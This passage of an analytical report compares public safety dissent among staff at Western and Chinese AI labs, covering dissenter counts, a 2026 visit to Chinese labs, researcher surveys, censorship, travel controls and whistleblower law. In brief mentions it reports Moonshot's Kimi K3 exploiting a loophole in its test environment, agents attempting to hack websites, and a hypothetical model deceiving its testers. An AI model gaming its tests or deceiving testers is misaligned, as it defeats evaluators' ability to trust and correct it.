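| Mistral | None recorded by June 2026 | Hundreds |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Not counted | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Labs in Korea, Japan and the Gulf | Not counted | Varies widely |

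OpenAI's total is between 11 and 14. Eleven current and former employees signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, six of them anonymously. Robinson, Jan Leike and Steven Adler would bring the total to 14 if none of them was an anonymous signatory. Fortune (2025) covered the departures of Leike, who publicly blamed a lack of attention to safety when he left in 2024, and Adler, who later said that labs were taking a risky gamble with humanity.

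Anthropic's five are Coxon, Benton, Hubinger, Marks and Jeff Wu, who told New York Magazine that Anthropic relies on a story about evil competitors to justify racing. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left in February 2026, is harder to classify because he was worried about several interconnected crises. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). DeepMind's four are Engels, Chughtai and the two signatories of the 2024 letter.

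Counting only whistleblowers, rather than all dissenters, would shrink these numbers and leave a much smaller gap between Anthropic and the Chinese labs. Coxon, for example, would no longer count. Fortune (2026) quoted Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, as saying that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed no private information about either company.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the best candidate for a public safety dissenter is Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its Grok chatbot. According to The American Bazaar, his lawsuit concerns discriminatory behaviour and the spread of information about weapons of mass destruction. Only the weapons complaint could count as catastrophic risk. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes an anonymous former employee as saying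 there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI, although the complaints there were largely about sexual content. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety efforts, thanked Musk when leaving the company.

The zeros for Meta and Mistral come from the Future of Life Institute's review of how companies treat employees who raise concerns. The institute found "no public or media record" of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks at Mistral, and used the same words for DeepSeek and Zhipu. Meta's entry is about Wynn-Williams and agreements that restrict criticism. Alibaba's is about an employee who publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in 2021. The company fired the manager and then the employee, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation.

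The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it missed the events of September and Kim's lawsuit, which Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covered eight days after the cutoff. Its review also depends on what reaches the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that norms such as information-sharing are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The public might therefore learn of a dispute at OpenAI but not of the same dispute at DeepSeek.

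No comparable review exists for Microsoft, Amazon, Naver in South Korea, Sakana AI in Japan or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The copied list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* includes one person each from Microsoft and Amazon, and nobody from a Korean, Japanese or Gulf lab. The list is as poor a guide to dissent in those places as it is to dissent in China. A proper count would need searches in Korean, Japanese and Arabic.

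Headcounts are another weak point, for Google as well as the Chinese internet giants. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee (2026), so the 191 who signed on the first day were about one in a thousand of its staff. They were a much larger share of the people who build Gemini, but nobody outside Google knows how much larger.

Even with these problems, known dissent is heavily concentrated in three companies. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 15,000 staff between them, which is a guess, their 20 or so dissenters amount to about four per 3,000 people. At the rate of Meta, xAI and Mistral, 3,000 people would probably have produced fewer than one dissenter. Part of the Chinese silence is therefore ordinary, and it looks strange mainly in comparison with the first three labs, which attracted many people already worried about AI, some of whom joined because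 of the danger.

Staff at the quiet Western labs may be silent for different reasons. Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, according to the institute, so people who are frightened of AI have little reason to apply there. Some of Meta's staff are clearly worried, because they signed the July petition, but what happened to Wynn-Williams may deter them from saying more.

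Anthropic is the best example of why silence shouldn't be taken as a sign that staff are content. Before September 2026 it had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff, as Nolan observed, and most of the criticism was aimed at OpenAI. A count of such rebukes in August would have shown almost as few at Anthropic as at Mistral, even though hundreds of Anthropic employees had signed the petition only weeks earlier.

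## Do staff at Chinese labs worry less about catastrophic risk?

The simplest explanation for the silence is that staff at Chinese labs are not very worried about catastrophic risk, but most of the direct evidence of their views comes from a single trip.

### What visitors heard in the spring of 2026

From 26 April to 4 May 2026, a group of writers and AI researchers, mostly from the United States and Britain, toured labs in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The group included Lambert, whose report drew the anonymous complaint about China's engineering culture. It also included Matt White, who oversees AI technology at the Linux Foundation, an organisation that supports open-source software, and Afra Wang, the only member who grew up in China.

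Another traveller, Kevin Xu, described the trip in *ChinAI Mood* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's Interconnects). He listed eleven organisations where he had spent time, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's Seed. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, where he thought the visitors looked like foreign dignitaries, and others over pizza, at dinner or in hotel lobbies.

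Lambert asked researchers about the economics of AI, its long-term social risks and how models ought to behave. These questions puzzled even brilliant people who spoke good English. He wrote on Interconnects that "their role is to build the best model" and that the questions were "a category error to them," meaning that they did not see such questions as part of their work.

When the group asked people to define AGI, several researchers at different labs said it is when AI can replace them. Kevin Xu heard hardly any worry in their voices. They were fascinated by whether people could build a machine more capable than its makers, and expected to move on happily to something else if it happened.

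Technicians at Moonshot were the bluntest, calling AI safety research "overrated", according to *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a China Chatbot newsletter by another member of the group. They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models because Moonshot had so little computing power. One said he worried more about the job market than about existential risks.

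White (2026), in *Eight Days in China*, reported that most major Chinese labs had safety researchers doing real work, but that conversations about safety centred on content moderation, regulatory compliance and misuse. He found little of the talk about existential risk that is common at Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought this was because Chinese institutions and regulators had different priorities, not because they were naive.

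Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, heard something similar on a separate trip in July. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their p(doom), the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said no and asked whether Americans did that. The professor also called *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI progress, "too political".

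The professor worked on AI safety for a living and still did not talk about doom the way Americans do. So when a 25-year-old engineer doesn't either, we can't infer much about how worried that engineer is.

The engineers did not think their systems were safe, either. A developer who trained agents told the visitors that the main challenge was stopping the agents from hacking websites. The developer's team had built its own safety framework, partly from METR's work. China Chatbot added that commercial competition was pushing companies to release agents as fast as possible. Benton and Engels quit over much the same combination of hard-to-control models and commercial pressure, but the people in these meetings treated it as a difficult engineering problem.

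Part of the difference may come from how lab staff picture advanced AI. Chinese labs define AGI as AI smart enough to do human work, rather than as a godlike system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Someone who pictures AGI as AI that can do human work will worry mainly about jobs, as Liu Shengyu and Chen Deli did.

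Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* agrees that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in human history, but makes exceptions of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who run two of the country's most important labs.

### Are Chinese labs too far behind to be frightened?

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies are debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach a level where they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance, according to Thorbecke, citing Reuters.

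Staff at Chinese labs may plausibly worry less because they haven't seen the most advanced models, though speeding up development to make them feel the danger would be an odd solution. Coxon became frightened when he learned what Anthropic's next models were supposed to do, and few people in China have seen anything comparable. Chinese labs are also short of computing power. According to Interconnected, one group of researchers was astonished when the visitors told them roughly how many chips OpenAI has for each of its researchers.

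But Chinese labs are not very far behind. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang (2026) cited a rough estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States led by about seven months. The OpenAI and DeepMind employees signed the letter on the right to warn in June 2024, when the best models in the world were much weaker than those DeepSeek and Moonshot release today. They were worried about where the technology was heading, which engineers in Beijing can see just as well.

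At least one of the risks has already occurred. The US-based organisation Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model exploited a loophole in its test environment during cybersecurity testing.

The Moonshot technicians' argument about computing power also gives no reason to think that superintelligence is safe. A shortage of chips suggests that Moonshot won't be the first to build superintelligence, which is a reason not to study it there. But if OpenAI builds it and loses control, that will be just as bad for people in Beijing.

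Someone who tells visitors that safety research is overrated could still believe that AI may well kill everyone. They might think that Americans will build the system that does it and that a small Chinese start-up can do nothing about it.

### What researchers say in surveys

Nobody seems to have published an anonymous survey of staff at Chinese frontier labs. The closest substitute is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), which reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In total, 2,778 researchers responded, about 15% of those contacted.

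Respondents who received a question about extinction got one of three versions:

- **Any cause.** 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.
- **Any cause within 100 years.** 655 people answered the same question with a time limit, and the median was again 5%.
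- **Loss of control.** 661 people estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would lead to that outcome. The median was 10%.

The last result is odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Different people answered each version, but the gap still suggests that the numbers are rough.

Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave extinction a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years sooner than everyone else. If Asian researchers were unusually relaxed about extinction, their median should have been lower and their forecast later.

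Another question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity. These are the median answers, which is why the rows do not add up to 100%:

| Region of first degree | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
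| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

The researchers who had studied in Asia were more hopeful overall, but their median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was the same. Someone who is optimistic about AI may therefore still think a catastrophe is possible.

"Asia" is a very rough stand-in for Chinese labs. It includes India, Japan and South Korea, as well as people who studied at Tsinghua and now work at Google. Grace and colleagues give no separate figure for China and do not say how many respondents each region had. The data also predate DeepSeek's rise. The researchers ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* listed the results only as "coming soon".

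The survey is some evidence against the claim that researchers educated in Asia dismiss the risk of human extinction, but it can't show that staff at Chinese labs are worried.

The visitors and the survey may both be right, because people can give a danger a 10% chance without thinking about it much. An engineer who would answer 5% or 10% on a survey might never bring the subject up at work. The median estimate for extinction was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Learning about these ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

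### How the Western warnings reached China

Chinese readers sometimes got a different warning from everyone else. Coxon's post, reproduced in Mok (2026), *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Three days later, 凤凰网 (Phoenix) ran *27岁AI研究员彻底退圈，发出严厉警告！曾任职OpenAI、Anthropic* (2026), roughly "27-year-old AI researcher quits the field for good and issues a stern warning", which gave the date as 本世纪末, the end of this century.

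That moved the deadline back by about 70 years, to when Coxon would be around 100. The rest of the article was still alarming. It correctly reported his view that superhuman systems able to break into anything would arrive soon, and that senior people in the industry were more frightened than they admitted publicly. We can't tell from one article how many other Chinese outlets made the same mistake.

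The error probably had little effect on the labs. China blocks X, but every researcher White spoke to read it daily. Coxon posted on X, and Hubinger replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Labenz learned that one big Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and files a daily report. Many people at Chinese labs must therefore know about the warnings, even if they disagree with them.

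### Recursive self-improvement under other names

Coxon's biggest fear was recursive self-improvement, and many Western researchers share it. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. None of the 25 was listed as working at a Chinese lab. Field and colleagues also reported, from what they called limited data, that people in Chinese AI circles were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster without human help.

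Zilan Qian, the Oxford researcher whom Thorbecke cited, has contrasted American and Chinese ideas about where AI is going. In Wang's summary, Silicon Valley imagines software that repeatedly improves itself, while Chinese thinking converges on human-level intelligence that has to interact with the physical world. The Chinese version is a tool for factories, hospitals and roads, and it is much easier to imagine people staying in charge of a tool than of a program that keeps redesigning itself.

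This is compatible with Qian's argument that Westerners underestimate Chinese work on recursive self-improvement. A company can advertise factory robots while its engineers use AI to automate more and more of their own research.

The researchers in China who defined AGI as AI that can replace them were arguably describing automated AI research, since AI research is their job. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed were afraid of this, but the researchers in China described it with curiosity. It's possible that nobody in the room called it recursive self-improvement.

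As early as 2015, Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, named recursive self-improvement as one way machines might surpass the human brain, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He was hopeful about the result but admitted it might bring "angels or devils". Liu Shengyu's essay also touched on recursive self-improvement. A visitor who asks only about "existential risk" or an "intelligence explosion" could easily miss people who have thought about the same problem in different terms.

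### Why conversations with visitors are weak evidence

In his original post, Lambert attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss wider issues to their "extreme humility", and wrote that they did not want to comment on things they were not informed about. On 7 May he replaced that explanation, writing that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be structured and changed.

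The correction matters because people who are quiet out of humility probably don't have strong opinions to share, while people who have learned to avoid certain subjects may have strong opinions and not tell a visiting American.

Wang made a similar criticism of Lambert's explanation. She thinks the Chinese state decides what the future should look like and leaves companies to build it. Under this unwritten arrangement, questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life are for the state and the academics it funds to answer. She saw the researchers' stock answer about being replaced as "the wisdom of what not to say". She thought it was the safest hope to express in front of Westerners who might write everything down.

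Kevin Xu thought it was a coincidence that people at different labs gave the same answer. Wang's explanation is better, but the answer may simply be a good joke about losing your job to your own creation, which would spread quickly among young researchers who know one another and read the same posts on X.

The setting also affected what people said. In a conference room, a well-respected Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers worried that ordinary individuals could drive progress at the frontier. Openly released models make that possible. But when China Chatbot's writer asked directly whether open-source AI was a concern, the expert paused, said no and gave an answer close to the official line about helping developing countries. In private conversations on the same trip, the writer gathered that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would be a problem in the wrong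 hands.

The companies had their own reasons for hosting the group. The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source who called the trip a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. China Chatbot's writer warned that the group usually met only a few people at each company, and that those people were doing their best to make a good impression.

The Moonshot technicians who called safety research "overrated" probably meant it, since anyone trying to impress Western AI experts would probably have claimed to care deeply about safety.

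The travellers sat in many of the same meetings, and some read one another's drafts, so their reports don't independently confirm one another. Even so, they came away with different impressions of how people talked about AI replacing workers. White wrote that nobody he met in eight days described their work on agents as building tools to replace their colleagues, while Kevin Xu heard several people look forward to being replaced by AI.

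A rough calculation shows how much the trip can rule out. Suppose the visitors had frank conversations about extinction with 30 randomly chosen employees, a number invented for illustration. If 20% of all staff were worried and willing to say so, the chance of meeting no such employee would be 0.8^30, or about 1 in 800. If only 5% were, the chance would be 0.95^30, or about 1 in 5.

Lambert, Kevin Xu, Wang and China Chatbot's writer do not describe meeting anyone at a lab who feared extinction. This is good evidence that staff openly express this fear much less often at Chinese labs than at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence against a worried minority of 5%, which would produce about one public dissenter at the Western rate estimated earlier. It is no evidence against a larger group who hide their worry from foreigners.

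Kevin Xu thinks the researchers do worry less, but for political reasons. They agreed that AI should not do bad things, and thought their government could and should prevent it. A worried researcher in America can go on podcasts, lobby politicians or campaign for a new law. An ordinary researcher in China has no similar way to influence policy, "so why waste your time and energy?" If Xu is right, letting researchers speak freely would not produce a Chinese Coxon straight away, because most of them have never had much reason to think about catastrophic risk.

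## Political risk: what could happen to an employee who spoke out

If Kevin Xu is right, Chinese researchers don't dwell on catastrophic risk because they could do nothing about it. Many may instead worry about it but be afraid to say so.

### The argument that control explains the quiet

In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Yaqiu Wang (2026), a human rights researcher, warns against taking that enthusiasm at face value. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, an article for the American law and security publication Lawfare, she attributes the public silence to "control, not consent".

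One of her examples is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University. Lao criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019, and later warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

Another is Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within two weeks, regulators halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group. Ma then largely withdrew from public life, but he spoke to rural teachers by video within three months, so Wang's description of a five-year disappearance from public view is a little too strong.

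The most recent example is that of Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who co-founded Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, and sold it to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the two, who lived in Singapore, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The following month, the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

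Wang also argues that a worried person in China has nobody to turn to. Since 2012 the government has crushed independent campaign groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. A Chinese engineer would get little of the help that an American who accuses an AI company of recklessness can expect from journalists, lawyers and digital rights organisations.

These cases show that the authorities will act against prominent people who cross them, however rich or respected. But none of these people got into trouble for calling AI dangerous. Lao criticised state surveillance, Ma criticised regulators, and the Manus founders sold a company to Americans. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a Moonshot engineer who said that the company spends too little on safety.

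The same article gives three closer examples of censorship. Censors removed pieces in which writers urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. The last is a common complaint among designers, and if censors remove that, an engineer can't easily guess what else they will remove.

### Travel limits

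In May 2026, news broke that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) attributed this to anonymous sources. Academics and executives of state-owned companies had faced such controls for years, but Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) noted that extending them to private AI companies was new. It was unclear whether seniority or role determined who needed approval.

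By late September, the controls also required the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives to get permission even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (roughly "Afraid they'll all run off to America?"; 黃, 2026) summarised this for Taiwanese readers from a second Bloomberg report. The requirement was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list.

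Formal rules on leaving the country also took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving for breaking export-control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security". The other exit bans in Article 4 last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Article 6 lets the authorities withhold their reasons when giving them could affect national security.

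Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). But the rules are narrower than some headlines implied. 宋 and 管 (2026) explain in *841 号令深度解读*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that the rules create no general requirement to get approval before leaving China. The approvals Bloomberg described presumably rest on other powers or on informal instructions.

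The rules took effect a week after Coxon resigned, but they can't be a response to him because the government published them on 31 July, before he resigned. The travel controls are reportedly meant to keep technology and expertise from reaching the United States. There is no report of anyone losing permission to travel over a remark about AI safety.

Even so, the travel controls give a worried employee more to lose. AI researchers travel to conferences, and some have children studying abroad. An official can refuse a travel request without accusing anyone, and people outside the family may never find out.

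Employees could speak more freely after moving abroad, but the controls make moving harder too. The Manus founders had already moved, yet they could not leave China after a trip to Beijing. 黃 reports that engineers may now have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life overseas. But the approvals Bloomberg described date from 2026, so they can't explain why nobody spoke out in 2024 or 2025.

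### The campaign against pessimism

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews and registers public AI services and oversees online content. On 22 September 2025 it announced a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions". *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Shijie Wang, 2025) lists the campaign's four targets: stirring up extreme antagonism between groups, promoting fear and anxiety, stoking online hostility, and dwelling too much on pessimism. Because the criteria were vague, platforms hid or deleted posts indiscriminately out of caution.

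On the first day, the education influencer Zhang Xuefeng lost all his accounts, which had 65 million followers between them. He had often talked about how hard it is for graduates to find work. The authorities did not explain the ban or the accounts' return a month later. In his first livestream after the ban, Zhang said that graduates of any subject could find satisfying jobs.

The CAC targeted "negative sentiments" again in the weeks around the 2026 Spring Festival, according to *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026).

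In September 2026, Phoenix and Huxiu both reported claims that AI could kill everyone within a few years. Such claims clearly promote fear and anxiety, so if the censors do count them as forbidden pessimism, they don't enforce the ban consistently. They may also object less when the companies accused of gambling with people's lives are American.

### Topic, target and form

An employee could get into trouble for what a warning is about, for whom it criticises, or for how many people join in. These risks differ greatly in size.

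Harm from AI looks like a fairly safe topic, since official bodies discuss it themselves. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the official trade union newspaper warned that AI threatened 70 million jobs and called for oversight of algorithms. On 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" about how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. *China’s AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes such a clear official call to slow adoption as new.

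The target of a post matters more. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs campaigns to protect companies from hostile posts as well as campaigns to protect the public from gloomy ones. One that began in March 2024 was aimed at accounts that spread false information about companies and entrepreneurs, some of them allegedly for extortion, according to a timeline from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. In 2026 the CAC ordered another campaign, against "malicious hyping" of information about companies, as translated in Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026).

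These campaigns are not meant to stop honest warnings about a lab. But a platform can't check what happened in a training run, so if Alibaba complained about a post, deleting it would be the easy choice. Even jokes about managers may be risky. A widely shared list of content flagged in the 2025 campaign included mockery of "bizarre bosses", according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025).

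Criticism of a lab can also become unintended criticism of the state. Suppose a DeepSeek engineer argued that releasing the weights of very capable models is reckless because nobody can take them back. The engineer would also be criticizing national strategy, which has included open-source software since the five-year plan of 2021. Xi Jinping promised in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation with the world, and Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks a reversal is now impossible. A call to slow down would conflict with the State Council's target of 70% AI penetration of the economy and society within two years.

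The form dissent takes is probably the most dangerous part. According to Kris Li, writing for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, Chen Guojiang, an advocate for food delivery workers, was arrested in 2019 for organising strikes and again in 2021 for exposing scandals at the delivery platform Ele.me. Ele.me belongs to Alibaba, so a case like this has already involved one of the seven companies in this comparison, though in a very different line of business.

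A Chinese version of the July petition would require people at rival companies to find one another and agree on demands to the government. The police could see that as organising. The campaign group China Labour Bulletin documented about 540 worker protests in China in the first four months of 2025, but such protests are mostly local disputes with one employer, often over unpaid wages, rather than campaigns across an industry.

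| Case | Subject | Target | Form | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Dongyan | Surveillance | The state | Alone | Deleted posts, suspended account |
| Jack Ma | Financial regulation | The state | Alone | Halted share sale, withdrawal from public life |
| Zhang Xuefeng | Probably graduate jobs | Nobody in particular | Alone | A month without his accounts |
| Chen Guojiang | Delivery workers | Ele.me | Organised | Two arrests |
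| Pangu post | Copying | Huawei | Alone and anonymous | None known |
| Liu Shengyu | Jobs and concentrated power | Anthropic and OpenAI | Alone | None known |

Coxon accused Anthropic of endangering people's lives. Nobody in the table made that accusation against a Chinese lab, so a DeepSeek engineer considering it would have no precedent.

### How unclear limits keep people quiet

When people don't know where the limit is, cautious ones avoid saying even things that would be allowed. David Bandurski of the China Media Project thinks Chinese regulators want this effect, because editors who don't know what is forbidden will be more cautious and nervous platforms will delete more.

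Social pressure can then lead people to misrepresent what they want or believe, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). This goes further than self-censorship, or withholding an opinion, because people may also praise things they privately dislike. Zhang Xuefeng's sudden optimism about every degree subject might be an example, but only he knows whether he meant it.

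In Kuran's account, each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition they need to see before they will join it. In a group of ten worried engineers, the first might speak regardless of what the others do, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. In that case, the first engineer speaks, the second follows, and eventually all ten have spoken.

Now suppose a rumour about travel bans makes the first engineer slightly more cautious, so he also waits for one other person to speak. Nobody speaks first, so all ten stay silent. They are all as worried as before, and nine of them are just as brave. But an outsider would think the ten had no concerns, and each engineer would think the same of the other nine. Some might wonder whether they were worrying about nothing.

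Kuran used this idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. It also fits events at Anthropic, where Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger, Marks and Benton to speak out within days.

Fear could produce complete silence without deterring everyone. In the earlier invented workforce with 20% of staff worried, the expected number of dissenters was 4.2 at the Western rate of speaking out. If fear made Chinese staff half as likely to speak, the expected number would be 2.1 and the chance of complete silence about 12%. If it made them a tenth as likely, the expected number would be 0.42 and the chance of silence about 66%.

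But preference falsification can explain the silence only if people at these labs are privately worried, and perhaps almost none are. The best hint of hidden worry is that China Chatbot's writer heard more concern about powerful open models in private than in a conference room. That was one subject on one trip, and the expert who gave the guarded answer did not work at a lab.

### What the law offers

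Chinese law gives some support to insiders who report a danger to the authorities. In 2019 the State Council called for whistleblower systems that would reward and strictly protect people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report threats to network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. In June 2026 the CAC opened a special channel for public reports about AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"* (2026).

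None of this fits a frontier lab very well. The 2019 document is policy guidance, so an employee can't sue under it. The Work Safety Law is about accidents in places like mines, factories and building sites, and no court is known to have applied it to a dangerous model. The CAC's channel is part of a campaign against abuses of AI applications, so it would suit a report of a scam better than a report that an unreleased model had deceived its testers. No Chinese law appears to specifically protect lab employees who report a catastrophic risk.

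An employee who tells the public has much less protection. The constitution promises freedom of speech, but courts don't strike down laws or punishments that violate it. An employer can sue for damage to its reputation. Under the Criminal Law, inventing reports of danger, epidemics or disasters, or knowingly spreading false ones, can lead to up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences are serious.

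An honest warning shouldn't count as knowingly false, but police may still punish someone for giving one, even if it proves right. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private WeChat group about a SARS-like illness. Police made him sign a reprimand for making untrue statements. They withdrew it and apologised to his family only after he had died of Covid-19. Many Chinese people think of Li when they hear the word 吹哨人, or whistleblower.

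Secrecy law limits what an employee can safely reveal. Lab staff normally owe their employer confidentiality, and serious trade-secret offences carry up to ten years in prison. Passing trade secrets to a foreign organisation is a separate offence with heavier penalties. The state secrets law also covers science and technology, and an engineer may not know whether officials would treat a test result as secret.

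This makes a confidential report to a ministry much safer than giving documents to a foreign journalist. It doesn't rule out a resignation like Coxon's, because he disclosed nothing private about either company. An employee who used internal test results to prove an accusation would be in far more danger than one who only said they were frightened.

California law gives whistleblowers limited protection. Its main whistleblower statute covers employees who report violations of the law to the government or inside their company. The biggest gap, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that the statute doesn't cover serious public dangers that break no law. A newer California law, SB 53, has partly filled this gap since January 2026. It protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, the federal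 government or their superiors. It would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pre-training and spoke out publicly on X.

U.S. federal law is similar. Since 2016, it has given people immunity for disclosing trade secrets, but only if they do so in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

The European Union's whistleblower directive goes further. It protects people who go public about breaches of EU law if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the public is in imminent danger. It has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

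So whistleblower law explains little of the difference between Coxon and his Chinese counterparts, since Coxon spoke out without its protection. He could reasonably expect that the worst Anthropic could do was sue him and that the government wouldn't get involved, but an engineer in Hangzhou can't be sure of that.

### Does fear explain the silence?

Political risk is a good explanation for why employees at Chinese labs have not produced a petition, but a weaker one for why none has publicly said "this frightens me."

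AI danger isn't taboo in China the way the Tiananmen massacre is. Government documents warn about loss of control, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, publishes risk ratings of Chinese models. Liu wrote about humanity destroying itself, and his essay was still online four days later. But these are all fairly safe ways to raise the subject. Concordia has good connections, and Liu praised his employer. Colville doubts that Chinese scientists who care about safety can "push against the grain" when the government wants something else.

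The superintelligence statement that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in October 2025 is harder to reconcile with the idea that fear keeps employees silent. It addressed a frightening topic, made a demand that conflicts with the race to build more powerful AI, and looked like campaigning. Zhang has suffered no known punishment, and his company went public in Hong Kong less than three months after he signed. But a chief executive has connections that a junior engineer lacks, and the statement accused no Chinese company of anything.

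No Chinese AI employee is known to have suffered for warning about catastrophic risk. This could mean that employees are too afraid to give such warnings, or that none has wanted to. Yaqiu Wang's cases can't settle which is true, because they show how the state treats people who challenge it, and a lab employee worried about extinction might have no objection to the state. The authorities may not know how they would treat such an employee, since they haven't yet had to decide.

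## Careers, workplaces and the lack of somewhere to go

An engineer who doesn't fear the police or the censors might still keep quiet for reasons to do with work. He may be too junior to know the company's plans, too busy to think about them, or unable to imagine what job he would do after speaking out. If this is common, Chinese labs will produce few public dissenters whatever their staff believe about catastrophic risk.

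### Who builds the models

Many of the people building China's leading models are still students. Kevin Xu wrote on Interconnected that on his tour in spring 2026 he kept meeting "interns" who were PhD students on one- or two-year placements. He said the labs treated them as full-time employees, with full access to data and computing power, and he put the average age in the mid-twenties. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, according to Interconnects.

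Chinese universities lack the chips for ambitious experiments, so professors lend their students to companies that have more. In return, the companies let the students publish papers jointly with their universities. The labs told Xu that they preferred fresh minds because the field is too new for experience to matter much.

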